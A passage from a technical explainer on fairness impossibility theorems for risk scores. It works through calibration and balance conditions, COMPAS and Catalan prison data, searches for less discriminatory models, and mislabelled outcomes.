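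$$(1 - p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = 1 - \frac{1 - p}{p}\,x.$$

This is the equation of a straight line. For the 200 borrowers, the lines are

$$y = 1 - 1.5x \ \text{(group A)}, \qquad y = 1 - 4x \ \text{(group B)}.$$

Both lines pass through x = 0, y = 1, and because their slopes differ, they meet only there. At that point the average score is 0 for repayers and 1 for defaulters. Since scores must lie between 0 and 1, every repayer scores 0 and every defaulter scores 1.

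The scores in the example are calibrated, so each group is on its own line. Group A is at x = 0.30, y = 0.55, and group B is at x = 0.15, y = 0.40. The balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point.

If base rates are equal, the two groups have the same line and can share any point on it. For example, if 40% of each group defaulted and both groups had A's scores, the scores would be calibrated, informative and balanced for both classes.

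If statistical parity takes the place of calibration, the two lines cross where x = y instead, which is the three-way conflict again.

Better statistical methods do not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds even if the lender already knows the exact default rate for every combination of features. To remove the conflict through better prediction, the lender would need features that determine who defaults.

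### The class averages of a calibrated score

For a calibrated score, we can calculate both class averages from the base rate and the spread of the scores. Among people with score s, a share s default. This means that the average of S × Y is the same as the average of S², and so

$$E[S \mid Y = 1] = \frac{E[S^2]}{p} = \frac{p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S)}{p}, \qquad E[S \mid Y = 0] = \frac{E[S] - E[S^2]}{1 - p} = \frac{p - p^2 - \mathrm{Var}(S)}{1 - p}.$$

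Now define

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{p(1 - p)}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the outcome, so v is the share of that variance which the score explains. It is 0 if everyone in the group gets the base rate as their score, and 1 if prediction is perfect. The averages become

$$E[S \mid Y = 1] = p + (1 - p)\,v, \qquad E[S \mid Y = 0] = p\,(1 - v).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves v, so for a calibrated score v is the class difference.

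In group A, 60% of people score 0.6 and 40% score 0.1, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.06. Dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 gives v = 0.25. In group B, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04, and dividing by 0.16 also gives 0.25. The formulas give 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 for A's defaulters and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for its repayers. For B they give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. All four match the averages we calculated directly.

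When v is the same in both groups, both balance gaps equal

$$(p_A - p_B)(1 - v).$$

With base rates of 0.40 and 0.20, better prediction has the following effect.

| v in both groups | Defaulters' averages (A, B) | Repayers' averages (A, B) | Each balance gap | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
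| 0.50 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With v = 0, the lender judges people only by their group, and a repayer in A scores twice as high as a repayer in B. As the lender learns more about individuals, the group's base rate has less influence on each person's score, and the balance gaps shrink. The statistical parity gap stays the same, because this information does not change how many people in each group default.

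### Predictive parity and error rates

Chouldechova proved a version of the conflict for yes-or-no decisions, using the predictive parity condition that Northpointe had defended. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of people above the cut-off who have the outcome. In a group of N people, there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives and pN × TPR true positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal gives

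$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{1 - \mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times \mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the ratio of FPR to TPR must differ between them. In the Broward County data, the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With exactly equal PPVs, the ratio of FPR to TPR would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. It was 1.39 times as high because PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants.

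Suppose instead that a tool had the same error rates for both groups, giving a higher-risk score to 65% of the people with a new arrest and 35% of the people without one. With these base rates, 66% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk score would have a new arrest, compared with 55% of the white defendants. This would satisfy Northpointe's critics, but a higher-risk score would now mean a different risk for each group.

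Chouldechova does not mention one exception. If a lender flags half of the defaulters in each group and no repayers, the PPV is 100% in both groups, the true-positive rates are both 50% and the false-positive rates are both zero. This is not perfect prediction, because the lender has missed half of the defaulters. The exception requires a kind of evidence that is never wrong, which a tool for predicting arrests is unlikely to have.

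Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates affect punishment. If every defendant above the cut-off gets the same extra penalty, the average penalties of two groups differ by that extra penalty times the difference in the shares above the cut-off. If a higher-risk score added ten days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would have spent about 2.1 more days in jail on average than white defendants with no new arrest (10 × 0.214).

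### Keeping calibration and one balance condition

A calibrated score usually cannot meet both balance conditions, so a natural compromise is to require only one. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). They define the "generalized" false-positive rate as the average score of the negative class, and the "generalized" false-negative rate as 1 minus the average score of the positive class. Their "Equalized Odds" therefore means both balance conditions together, although the term usually refers to yes-or-no decisions.

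For a calibrated score, the generalized false-positive rate is p(1 − v) and the generalized false-negative rate is (1 − p)(1 − v). If A has the higher base rate, equal false-positive rates require the score to predict better in A than in B, while equal false-negative rates require it to predict better in B. The score can therefore equalise both rates only if v is 1 in both groups. Pleiss and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated score can equalise one weighted sum of the two rates across groups, but only a perfect score can equalise two different ones.

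If the lender cannot improve its predictions for either group, it can get equal rates only by making its predictions worse for one. Pleiss and colleagues do this by randomly picking some members of the better-predicted group and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and no other method gets equal rates with fewer errors.

Suppose v is 0.5 in both groups, so that defaulters average 0.70 in A and 0.60 in B. To equalise these averages, the lender gives a random third of A's members a score of 0.4. A's defaulters now average ⅔ × 0.70 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.60, the same as B's. But the average for A's repayers rises from 0.20 to 0.27, while the average for B's stays at 0.10, so the gap among repayers grows from 0.10 to 0.17.

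This method is useless for the original 200 borrowers, where v = 0.25. Equalising the defaulters' averages would mean giving everyone in A a score of 0.4. Equalising the repayers' averages would require better predictions for A, because A's repayers average 0.30 and no calibrated score can raise the average for B's repayers above 0.20.

Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same problem with COMPAS. They wanted Black and white defendants with no new arrest to have the same average score, but this would have required making the predictions for white defendants worse than giving everyone the base rate. On adult income data, they could equalise the generalized false-negative rates of men and women, but the difference in false-positive rates grew. Only a heart disease model needed little change, and there they equalised a weighted sum of the two error rates, which left each rate unequal between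 the groups.

"On Fairness and Calibration" concludes that it may be better in practice to choose either calibration or equal error rates. Randomly replacing scores is also hard to defend to the people it affects. A borrower with excellent finances could get a worse score by chance, and the only benefit would be a smaller difference between two averages.

### Weaker forms of calibration

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes two common responses to these results, which are to relax the conditions until they are compatible or to give some of them priority. Calibration is a natural condition to relax because the two-lines proof uses only a small part of it.

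Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, replace it with a condition called base rate tracking. This requires the difference between average score and base rate to be the same in both groups:

$$E[S \mid A] - p_A = E[S \mid B] - p_B.$$

Calibration implies base rate tracking, because it makes the difference between average score and base rate zero in both groups. But scores can track base rates without being calibrated. In one example, two-thirds of the first group have the outcome and everyone in it scores 5/6, while one-third of the second group have the outcome and everyone in it scores 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 too high, so tracking holds, but calibration fails because neither score matches the actual risk.

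Tracking, the weaker condition, still conflicts with the two balance conditions. It requires the gap between the groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, p_A − p_B. The balance conditions make the gap in average scores (p_A − p_B) × D, where D is the average score of positives minus the average score of negatives. If base rates differ, all three conditions can hold only when D is 1, which means that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. A lender therefore cannot avoid the conflict by using scores that are inflated by the same amount in both groups.

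Stewart and colleagues state the same conclusion, without proof, for a version that requires E[S | A]/p_A to equal E[S | B]/p_B. This version has exceptions. The lender who flags half of all defaulters and no repayers gives each group an average score equal to half its base rate, and meets both balance conditions without predicting perfectly. Giving everyone a score of 0 is another exception.

Matsui Smola and Smola relax calibration differently. They require people with the same score to have the same risk whichever group they belong to, but the risk does not have to equal the score. This suits COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities. They combine this condition with separation, the strict form of the balance conditions. If base rates differ, each score must correspond to a risk of 0 or 1, so prediction is again perfect.

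Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a much weaker condition that avoids the conflict. This condition, "spanning", requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. Suppose the lender uses scores of 0.5 and 0 in group A and 0.65 and 0.15 in group B, instead of 0.6 and 0.1 in both. Defaulters now average 0.45 in each group and repayers average 0.20, so both balance conditions hold. Spanning holds too, because the base rates, 0.40 in group A and 0.20 in group B, are within their groups' score ranges.

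But these scores are misleading. In A, 10% of the people with a score of 0 default, and the average score of 0.30 is well below the base rate. In B, the average score of 0.25 is above the base rate. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that spanning is weak and do not claim it is enough for fairness. Spanning excludes little besides scores that are all too high or all too low for a group.

### Equal error rates at one cut-off

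Calibration conflicts with equal class averages, but a calibrated score can still produce equal error rates at a particular cut-off. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people, in which 40 people in one group and 10 in the other have the outcome. In each group, a classifier flags everyone who has the outcome and a fifth of those who don't, so both groups have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 20%.

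To calibrate the scores, we give each flagged person a score equal to the share of flagged people in their group who have the outcome. That score is 40/42 (0.95) in one group and 10/18 (0.56) in the other. Everyone else scores 0. At a cut-off of 0.5, the error rates are equal, but the average scores of the positive classes are 0.95 and 0.56.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates. At those error rates, the share of people with the outcome in each group must be at least as high as the cut-off among those flagged and below it among everyone else. They applied their method to COMPAS and removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failed attempt by Pleiss and colleagues, who were trying to equalise an average over all cut-offs.

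The method usually reduces accuracy. For the 200 borrowers and a cut-off of 0.3, the lender could randomly choose 23% of A's borrowers with a score of 0.6 and move them below the cut-off, and randomly choose 23% of B's borrowers with a score of 0.1 and move them above it. The recalibrated scores would be 0.60 and 0.23 in A, and 0.36 and 0.10 in B. The true-positive rate would be 69% and the false-positive rate 31% in both groups. But some low-risk people in B would be refused loans because of a random draw, and a lender with a different cut-off, such as 0.5, would refuse nobody in B. More informative data reduce this loss of accuracy, and Reich and Vijaykumar find that such data also make equal error rates possible in more cases.

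### Which combinations can hold

The table assumes that base rates differ and that both groups contain people with and without the outcome.

| Combination | Can it hold? | Price or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and both balance conditions | Only if the class difference is zero | The score does not separate the classes on average |
| Statistical parity and one balance condition | Yes | The gap in the other class stays open unless the class difference is zero |
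| Both balance conditions without calibration | Yes | Scores misstate the risk in at least one group |
| Calibration and statistical parity | No | No exception, even for perfect prediction |
| Calibration and both balance conditions | Only with perfect prediction | The features must determine the outcome |
| Calibration and one balance condition | Sometimes | The score must predict better in one group, and the gap in the other class stays open unless prediction is perfect |
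| Base rate tracking and both balance conditions | Only with perfect prediction | The same as for calibration |
| Spanning and both balance conditions | Yes | Scores can be far from the actual risks |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds, with some true positives | Only with no false positives | The decision-maker may still miss many people who have the outcome |
| Calibrated scores and equalized odds at one cut-off | Sometimes | Class averages still differ, and decisions are usually less accurate |

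## How large the gaps must be, and how far another model can shrink them

When base rates differ, a useful score cannot bring all three gaps to zero, but it may be able to make all three small. The equation that splits the overall gap tells us how small. Write G for the overall gap, G₁ and G₀ for the positive-class and negative-class gaps, and D_B for the class difference in group B. Rearranging gives

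$$(p_A - p_B)\,D_B = G - \big[p_A G_1 + (1 - p_A)\,G_0\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the two balance gaps, so in absolute value it cannot exceed the larger of them. Therefore

$$|G| + \max(|G_1|, |G_0|) \ \ge\ |p_A - p_B| \times |D_B|.$$

The overall gap plus the larger balance gap is at least the base-rate difference times B's class difference. The same holds for A's class difference, so the larger of the two class differences sets the minimum for the sum.

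For the 200 borrowers, the limit is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The original scores have an overall gap of 0.20 and balance gaps of 0.15, for a total of 0.35. Two of the earlier changes to B's scores reduce this total to the limit. Adding 0.15 leaves all 0.05 in the overall gap, and adding 0.20 leaves it all in the balance gaps. Adding 0.175 splits it evenly between them.

| | A's average | B's average | Gap |
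|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Defaulters | 0.55 | 0.575 | −0.025 |
| Repayers | 0.30 | 0.325 | −0.025 |

No scores with this class difference can do better, because two numbers that add up to at least 0.05 cannot both be below 0.025.

Many auditors would accept gaps of 0.025, but in other cases at least one gap must be much larger. If the base rates differ by 0.4 and the class difference is 0.6, the total is at least 0.24, so at least one gap is 0.12 or more. Better prediction raises this minimum because it increases the class difference.

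A lender can also make the gaps look small by compressing the scale. Dividing all the original scores by ten gives 0.06 and 0.01, with gaps of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.015. Nobody's rank changes, and the lender refuses the same people if it divides the cut-off by ten too. The class difference shrinks to a tenth of its size, so anyone who reports small gaps should report the class difference with them.

The even split has a price, which is calibration. B's average score is now 0.375, although only 20% of B's borrowers default. For a calibrated score, G must equal p_A − p_B, and the equation with the groups exchanged becomes

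$$p_B G_1 + (1 - p_B)\,G_0 = (p_A - p_B)(1 - D_A).$$

So at least one balance gap must be as large as the right-hand side, which is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for the 200 borrowers. The original scores already have the smallest gaps that calibration allows at their class difference.

### Randomized cut-offs

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general form of the lower bound that also covers the features a model uses. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) is at least the base-rate difference times (TPR − FPR).

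They also describe a way to reach the bound. The decision-maker first estimates each person's chance of having the outcome, using a model fitted to other people's records, and then draws a cut-off for each person at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group. A group's selection rate and error rates are averages over the possible cut-offs, so they depend linearly on these probabilities. Linear programming can therefore find the probabilities that make TPR − FPR as large as possible while keeping the gaps within a chosen limit.

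At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender in our example refuses 60% of A and 20% of B, and both error rates differ by 30 points. The 40-point gap in refusals plus the 30-point gap in error rates makes 70 points, although the bound is only 0.2 × 50 = 10. The lender can reach the bound with the random changes from the previous section, which gave both groups a true-positive rate of 69% and a false-positive rate of 31%. It then refuses 46% of A and 38% of B, a gap of 7.7 points, which equals the new bound of 0.2 × 38.5.

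Narrowing this gap further while keeping error rates equal costs predictive value in proportion. If the lender ignores the scores of a random half of all applicants and simply accepts them, the gap in refusal rates halves, and so does TPR − FPR. Matsui Smola and Smola also work out what this means for mistakes. When error rates are equal across groups, the share of wrong decisions is at least

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1 - \frac{\text{gap in selection rates}}{|p_A - p_B|}\right),$$

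where p is the base rate of both groups together, here 0.30. A gap of 5 points means that at least 22.5% of the decisions are wrong. With no gap, at least 30% are wrong, and the lender could do as well by accepting everyone.

The method was tested on three datasets. The last column is the product of the two before it, and gives the gap in selection rates that remains when error rates are equal and the decisions are as informative as possible.

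| Data | Groups | Base-rate difference | Largest TPR − FPR | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men and women | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| California census data on income | White and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

The remaining gap is smaller for COMPAS than for the Californian data, even though the base rates differ more, because the predictions are much weaker.

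In all 30 runs, ten random splits of each dataset, the largest TPR − FPR with equal error rates matched the best that any cut-off could achieve in the group that was harder to predict. Equalizing the error rates therefore did not lower the best TPR − FPR available for that group. This does not hold in general. In our example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a TPR − FPR of 50 points in each group, and equalizing the error rates reduces both to 38.5.

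The bound follows from algebra, so no data could violate it, but the tests do show how well the fitted cut-offs work on new people. On held-out records, the gaps added up to 1.09 times the minimum for Adult Income, 1.005 times for the Californian data and 1.87 times for COMPAS. With only 5,278 defendants, however, the COMPAS result does not establish whether the cut-offs really missed the minimum.

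### Small tolerances

Few institutions need gaps of exactly zero. If each of the three gaps may be as large as γ, the bound limits the class difference to 2γ/|p_A − p_B|.

| Tolerance for each gap | Base rates 0.1 apart | Base rates 0.2 apart | Base rates 0.4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | No limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | No limit | No limit | 0.50 |

A tolerance of 0.05 easily allows a score like the one in our example, with a class difference of 0.25, but a tolerance of 0.01 does not.

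Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic about tolerances, but they consider a different set of conditions, the false-positive rates, false-negative rates and positive predictive value in Chouldechova's theorem. They do not require equal selection rates. They divided each rate into steps of 0.01 and counted the combinations that two groups could have. Allowing differences of up to 0.10 instead of none raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 0.05, they found many combinations as long as base rates differed by less than 0.2.

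A possible combination of rates may not be one that a model can achieve, so they also searched real records for 16 prediction tasks in five datasets. For each task, they looked for a list of people to select that met the tolerances without lowering the positive predictive value, which they capped at 70%. Some of the results follow.

| Outcome | Base rates | List sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Women 44%, men 49% | All |
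| Maths exam, Ukraine | Rural 40%, urban 28% | 5% to 90% of people |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Girls 4%, boys 11% | None |

The search used the recorded outcomes to build the lists. Bell and colleagues correctly reason that if a suitable list exists, so does a model that selects it, since a model could look up each person's row number. However, such a model would be useless for new applicants. The experiments show that such lists are mathematically possible, but not whether anyone could find one using only information available before the outcome.

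The optimism also does not carry over to statistical parity. Bell and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which overall accuracy replaces positive predictive value. With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates 0.2 apart, the formula allows 75% of all pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates. In these pairs the two rates differ by at most 50 percentage points, so perfect prediction is allowed. If equal selection rates replace equal accuracy, the share allowed is about the same, but the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 50 points, which rules out the best predictors.

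### Adjusted cut-offs in eight settings

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool that chooses separate and partly random cut-offs for each group. Narla ran eight evaluations, on subjects such as criminal justice, lending, law school and health care, with two or three standard models in each, for a total of 21 pairs of model and setting. The main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

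The tool reduced this difference in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 0.2, though five of those 14 use the same law school data and so are not independent. It increased the difference in 3 of the 4 pairs that started below 0.05. The other three pairs, all from health care, started between 0.05 and 0.2, and the tool reduced the difference in two of them.

Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person's result can move a group's selection rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 pairs improved. For the COMPAS model that used gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, the difference fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The last failure disappeared when the tool set its cut-offs on records the model had not been trained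 on.

The failures at the low end are harder to interpret. A difference between the highest and lowest rates cannot fall below zero, so a model that starts near zero has little room to improve. Two of the three cases come from farm loans, where the groups are types of business. With gradient boosting, the difference rose from 0.009 to 0.031, but the share of businesses flagged as likely defaulters also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Partnerships were flagged at 0.65 times the rate for corporations before the adjustment and 1.04 times after it, so the adjustment helped as measured by that ratio.

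A consumer lending model had the same side effect. Before the adjustment, it flagged less than 4% of borrowers, and it flagged those in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards it flagged every quartile at nearly the same rate, about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers default. The adjustment was not the only cause of the increase, because the tool also maximized balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates), while the original models used their default cut-off. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

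### Searching for another model

Separate cut-offs require the decision-maker to use each person's group, and US law can treat the explicit use of race or sex as discrimination in itself. The decision-maker can instead look for another model that ignores group membership, is about as accurate and has smaller gaps.

Coston and colleagues turned this into an optimization problem. An institution chooses one of the three gaps and says how much accuracy it is willing to lose. The search then solves

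$$\min_f \ \text{gap}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}(f) \le (1 + \delta) \times \text{loss}(\text{existing model}),$$

where loss is the average prediction error and δ might be 0.01. Most earlier methods did the reverse and minimized the loss for a fixed maximum gap. Coston and colleagues argue that a bank often knows what default rate it can tolerate but has no idea what gap in risk scores is acceptable. The search can also maximize the gap, which gives an auditor the whole range among models of similar accuracy, or minimize its absolute value.

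The algorithm combines the two goals into one quantity, the gap plus a penalty of λ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit. It repeatedly trains a model to minimize this quantity, raising λ when the models so far are too inaccurate and lowering it when they are more accurate than required. The result is a random mixture of models, which a final step reduces to at most two. Xu finds that two models are also enough for the best trade-off between separation and predictive value, and that each further reduction in the violation of separation lowers predictive value by at least as much as the one before.

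### The search applied to COMPAS

Coston and colleagues searched for alternatives to COMPAS among models that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. They allowed a training loss up to 1% above that of COMPAS and measured the gaps between Black and white defendants on the held-out half of ProPublica's data.

| Measure | Smallest gap found | Largest gap found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
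| Statistical parity | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Balance for the positive class | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Balance for the negative class | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

On all three measures, COMPAS has a larger gap than the worst model the search found. Coston and colleagues conclude that the need for accuracy cannot justify these gaps. This is strong evidence, since two ordinary facts about a defendant were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy. But some of the difference may come from how the scores are scaled. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so they may be more spread out than the other models' scores, which would widen all three gaps.

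The table's minimum gaps of −0.060, 0.049 and 0.044 come from separate searches, and no single useful score could have all three. Black defendants have the higher base rate in these data, so a useful score with positive gaps in both classes must also have a positive overall gap.

The minima have another problem. If a model has an overall gap of −0.060, the weighted average of its two balance gaps must be below −0.060, so at least one of the two must also be below −0.060. That is far below the reported minimum for either class. Either the searches for the balance gaps ended before finding the lowest values, or the three searches covered slightly different sets of models. Coston and colleagues suggest that closing the two balance gaps may be impossible without losing accuracy, but their own statistical parity result suggests otherwise for at least one class.

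The difference in base rates makes only a small part of COMPAS's gaps unavoidable. By the earlier split, 80% to 90% of the overall gap comes from gaps within the classes. The remaining 0.020 to 0.038 is also the lower bound on the sum of the overall gap and the larger balance gap. For COMPAS, that sum is 0.368, at least nine times the bound.

Reaching the bound would mean shifting scores by race and giving up calibration. A calibrated score would need larger balance gaps, averaging roughly 0.08 to 0.10 with base rates of 51% and 39% and the same difference in average score between the positive and negative classes as COMPAS. COMPAS's gaps average between 0.156 and 0.174, so calibration could account for a little over half of them.

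### How long to search

A company can lose a US disparate-impact case if it refuses to adopt an equally effective model with a smaller disparity, so it needs to know how hard to look for one. Researchers call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm, and usually measure the disparity by comparing selection rates.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, find that choosing at random among models of nearly equal accuracy gives much larger gaps than searching for the fairest one, so a company is unlikely to get a fair model by luck. However, they count every possible list of yes-or-no decisions for a set of people as a model, including many that no training method could produce. A real search may therefore shrink the gaps less.

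Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why good results on existing data are weak evidence that a model is useful. A rule could select the successful people in a company's old records, everyone who has applied since, and no one else. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. They conclude that courts will have to judge whether an alternative is reasonable, partly by how complex it is. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. This may matter little in practice, because generating other models of the same type sometimes reduced disparities on new data without lowering performance.

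*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop searching for a model with a smaller gap. Training usually involves chance, such as which records end up in the training set, so a company can retrain repeatedly and keep the model with the smallest gap. After t independent attempts, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/(t + 1), and it can reduce the gap by at most the amount that remains. The paper uses similar reasoning to derive an upper limit on the expected gain from one more model. A company can stop when that limit is too small to justify training another model, and show the calculation to a court.

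Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data. Among models trained in the same way, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so cost is not a good reason to skip a search like this. But each model used at most 3,000 records, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands. The researchers expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would leave less room to reduce the gap.

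The definition of "equally accurate" also matters. A limit on overall loss, like the one in the COMPAS search, allows a model to become less accurate for one group if it improves for the other. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group.

### A search in Catalan prisons

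Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, searched for a replacement for RisCanvi, a tool that has helped Catalan prisons assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. They built simple points-based models from data on about 10,000 releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Among models whose training performance was within 1% of the best, they looked for the one that minimized the largest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

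On the 2019 releases, the largest difference was about 5 percentage points. RisCanvi's false-negative rates differed by 15 points, and it missed 84% of the people who reoffended. The points-based models achieved most of this improvement without the search for fairness, with differences of 2.5 points in false-positive rates and 5.9 points in false-negative rates on the same people.

On the training data, the false-positive rates of the same models had differed by 30 points, so the gap changed a lot from one set of releases to another. The 2019 figures are also uncertain for small groups such as women, who make up under 4% of all releases in the data, which would be about 70 people in the test.

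Singh and Castillo recommend combining 78 of the fairer models and giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This policy wrongly flags 28% of the people who do not reoffend, compared with 43% for the points-based models without the fairness search. However, it misses 31% of those who do reoffend, compared with 17%. Its true-positive rate is 41 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Across the whole dataset, 50% of prisoners under 30 reoffended and 36% of older ones did. Because of this difference, even if the policy's error rates were exactly equal for the two age groups, it would flag younger prisoners at a rate about 6 percentage points higher than older ones.

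## When recorded outcomes are wrong or missing

The balance conditions and the base rates are calculated from recorded outcomes, which may be only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Prisons want to know who will reoffend, but their records contain only detected offences. A hospital looking for its sickest patients may have better data on the cost of their care than on their health. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the example of a university that wants students who will succeed and measures success by graduation within six years.

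Substitutes for the true outcome, such as medical costs used to measure health needs, cause the most trouble when they are less accurate for one group than for another. If doctors provide less care to one group's patients than to equally ill patients in another group, the first group's costs will understate its needs.

### Ten wrong records

Suppose that 10 of the 40 people in group A whom the bank recorded as defaulters had in fact repaid. All 10 had a score of 0.6, and group B's records are correct.

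| | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average score of A's defaulters | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average score of A's repayers | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Gap among defaulters | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gap among repayers | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Gap over everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of A's people at 0.6 who default | 60% | 43% |

Because of the wrong records, the bank counts ten of A's high-scoring repayers as defaulters and so misses some of the harm to A's repayers. The score also looks calibrated when it overstates the risk in A. The difference in base rates appears to account for 0.05 of the overall gap, but it accounts for only 0.025 after the correction.

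The effect of the correction on each balance gap depends on the scores of the people recorded in the wrong class. Moving them from A's positive class to its negative class lowers the positive-class average only if their average score is above 0.55, and lowers the negative-class average only if their average score is below 0.30. Both conditions cannot hold, so correcting errors of this kind never shrinks both gaps. If the ten were a typical sample of A's recorded defaulters, nine with a score of 0.6 and one with 0.1, the gap among defaulters would stay at 0.15 and the gap among repayers would still rise to 0.19.

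### Arrests and offences

The COMPAS data record new arrests, so they miss people who reoffend without being caught. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much of this error it would take to overturn findings about COMPAS. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

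For simplicity, the analysis assumes that police arrest no innocent people and that the records for Black defendants are complete. The only errors are then "hidden" reoffenders among white defendants, who make up a share α of all white defendants.

A small amount of hidden reoffending could overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated. If 4% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested (α = 0.04), some patterns of hidden reoffending would make COMPAS fail a standard test, and at α = 0.07, every pattern might. Since 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, an α of 0.07 means that about 15% of white reoffenders were not arrested. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders, under 1% of the white defendants, are enough to make COMPAS fail if they all have a score of 8. That is a worst case, but the number rises only to 30 when at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score can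 be hidden.

Errors in recorded outcomes can also make a well-calibrated risk score look miscalibrated. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a score that overestimated white offenders' risk of arrest. The score could still have been calibrated for reoffending if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates is harder to overturn. Suppose that white defendants really reoffend as often as Black defendants (51%), but that 12% of all white defendants reoffend without being caught. The gap in false-positive rates would shrink only if fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders had a higher-risk score, and the gap in false-negative rates would shrink only if more than 52% did. Both can't be true, so at least one gap would not shrink. Fogliato and colleagues find that for most patterns of hidden reoffending, the true gaps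 would be larger than the recorded ones.

Their formulas also limit how far each gap can shrink. For white defendants, the false-positive rate could be at most 29% and the false-negative rate at least 37%. The rates for Black defendants are 45% and 28%, so both disparities would remain even if the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Closing one of these gaps would require more than a quarter of all white defendants to have reoffended without it being recorded.

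### Equally common errors

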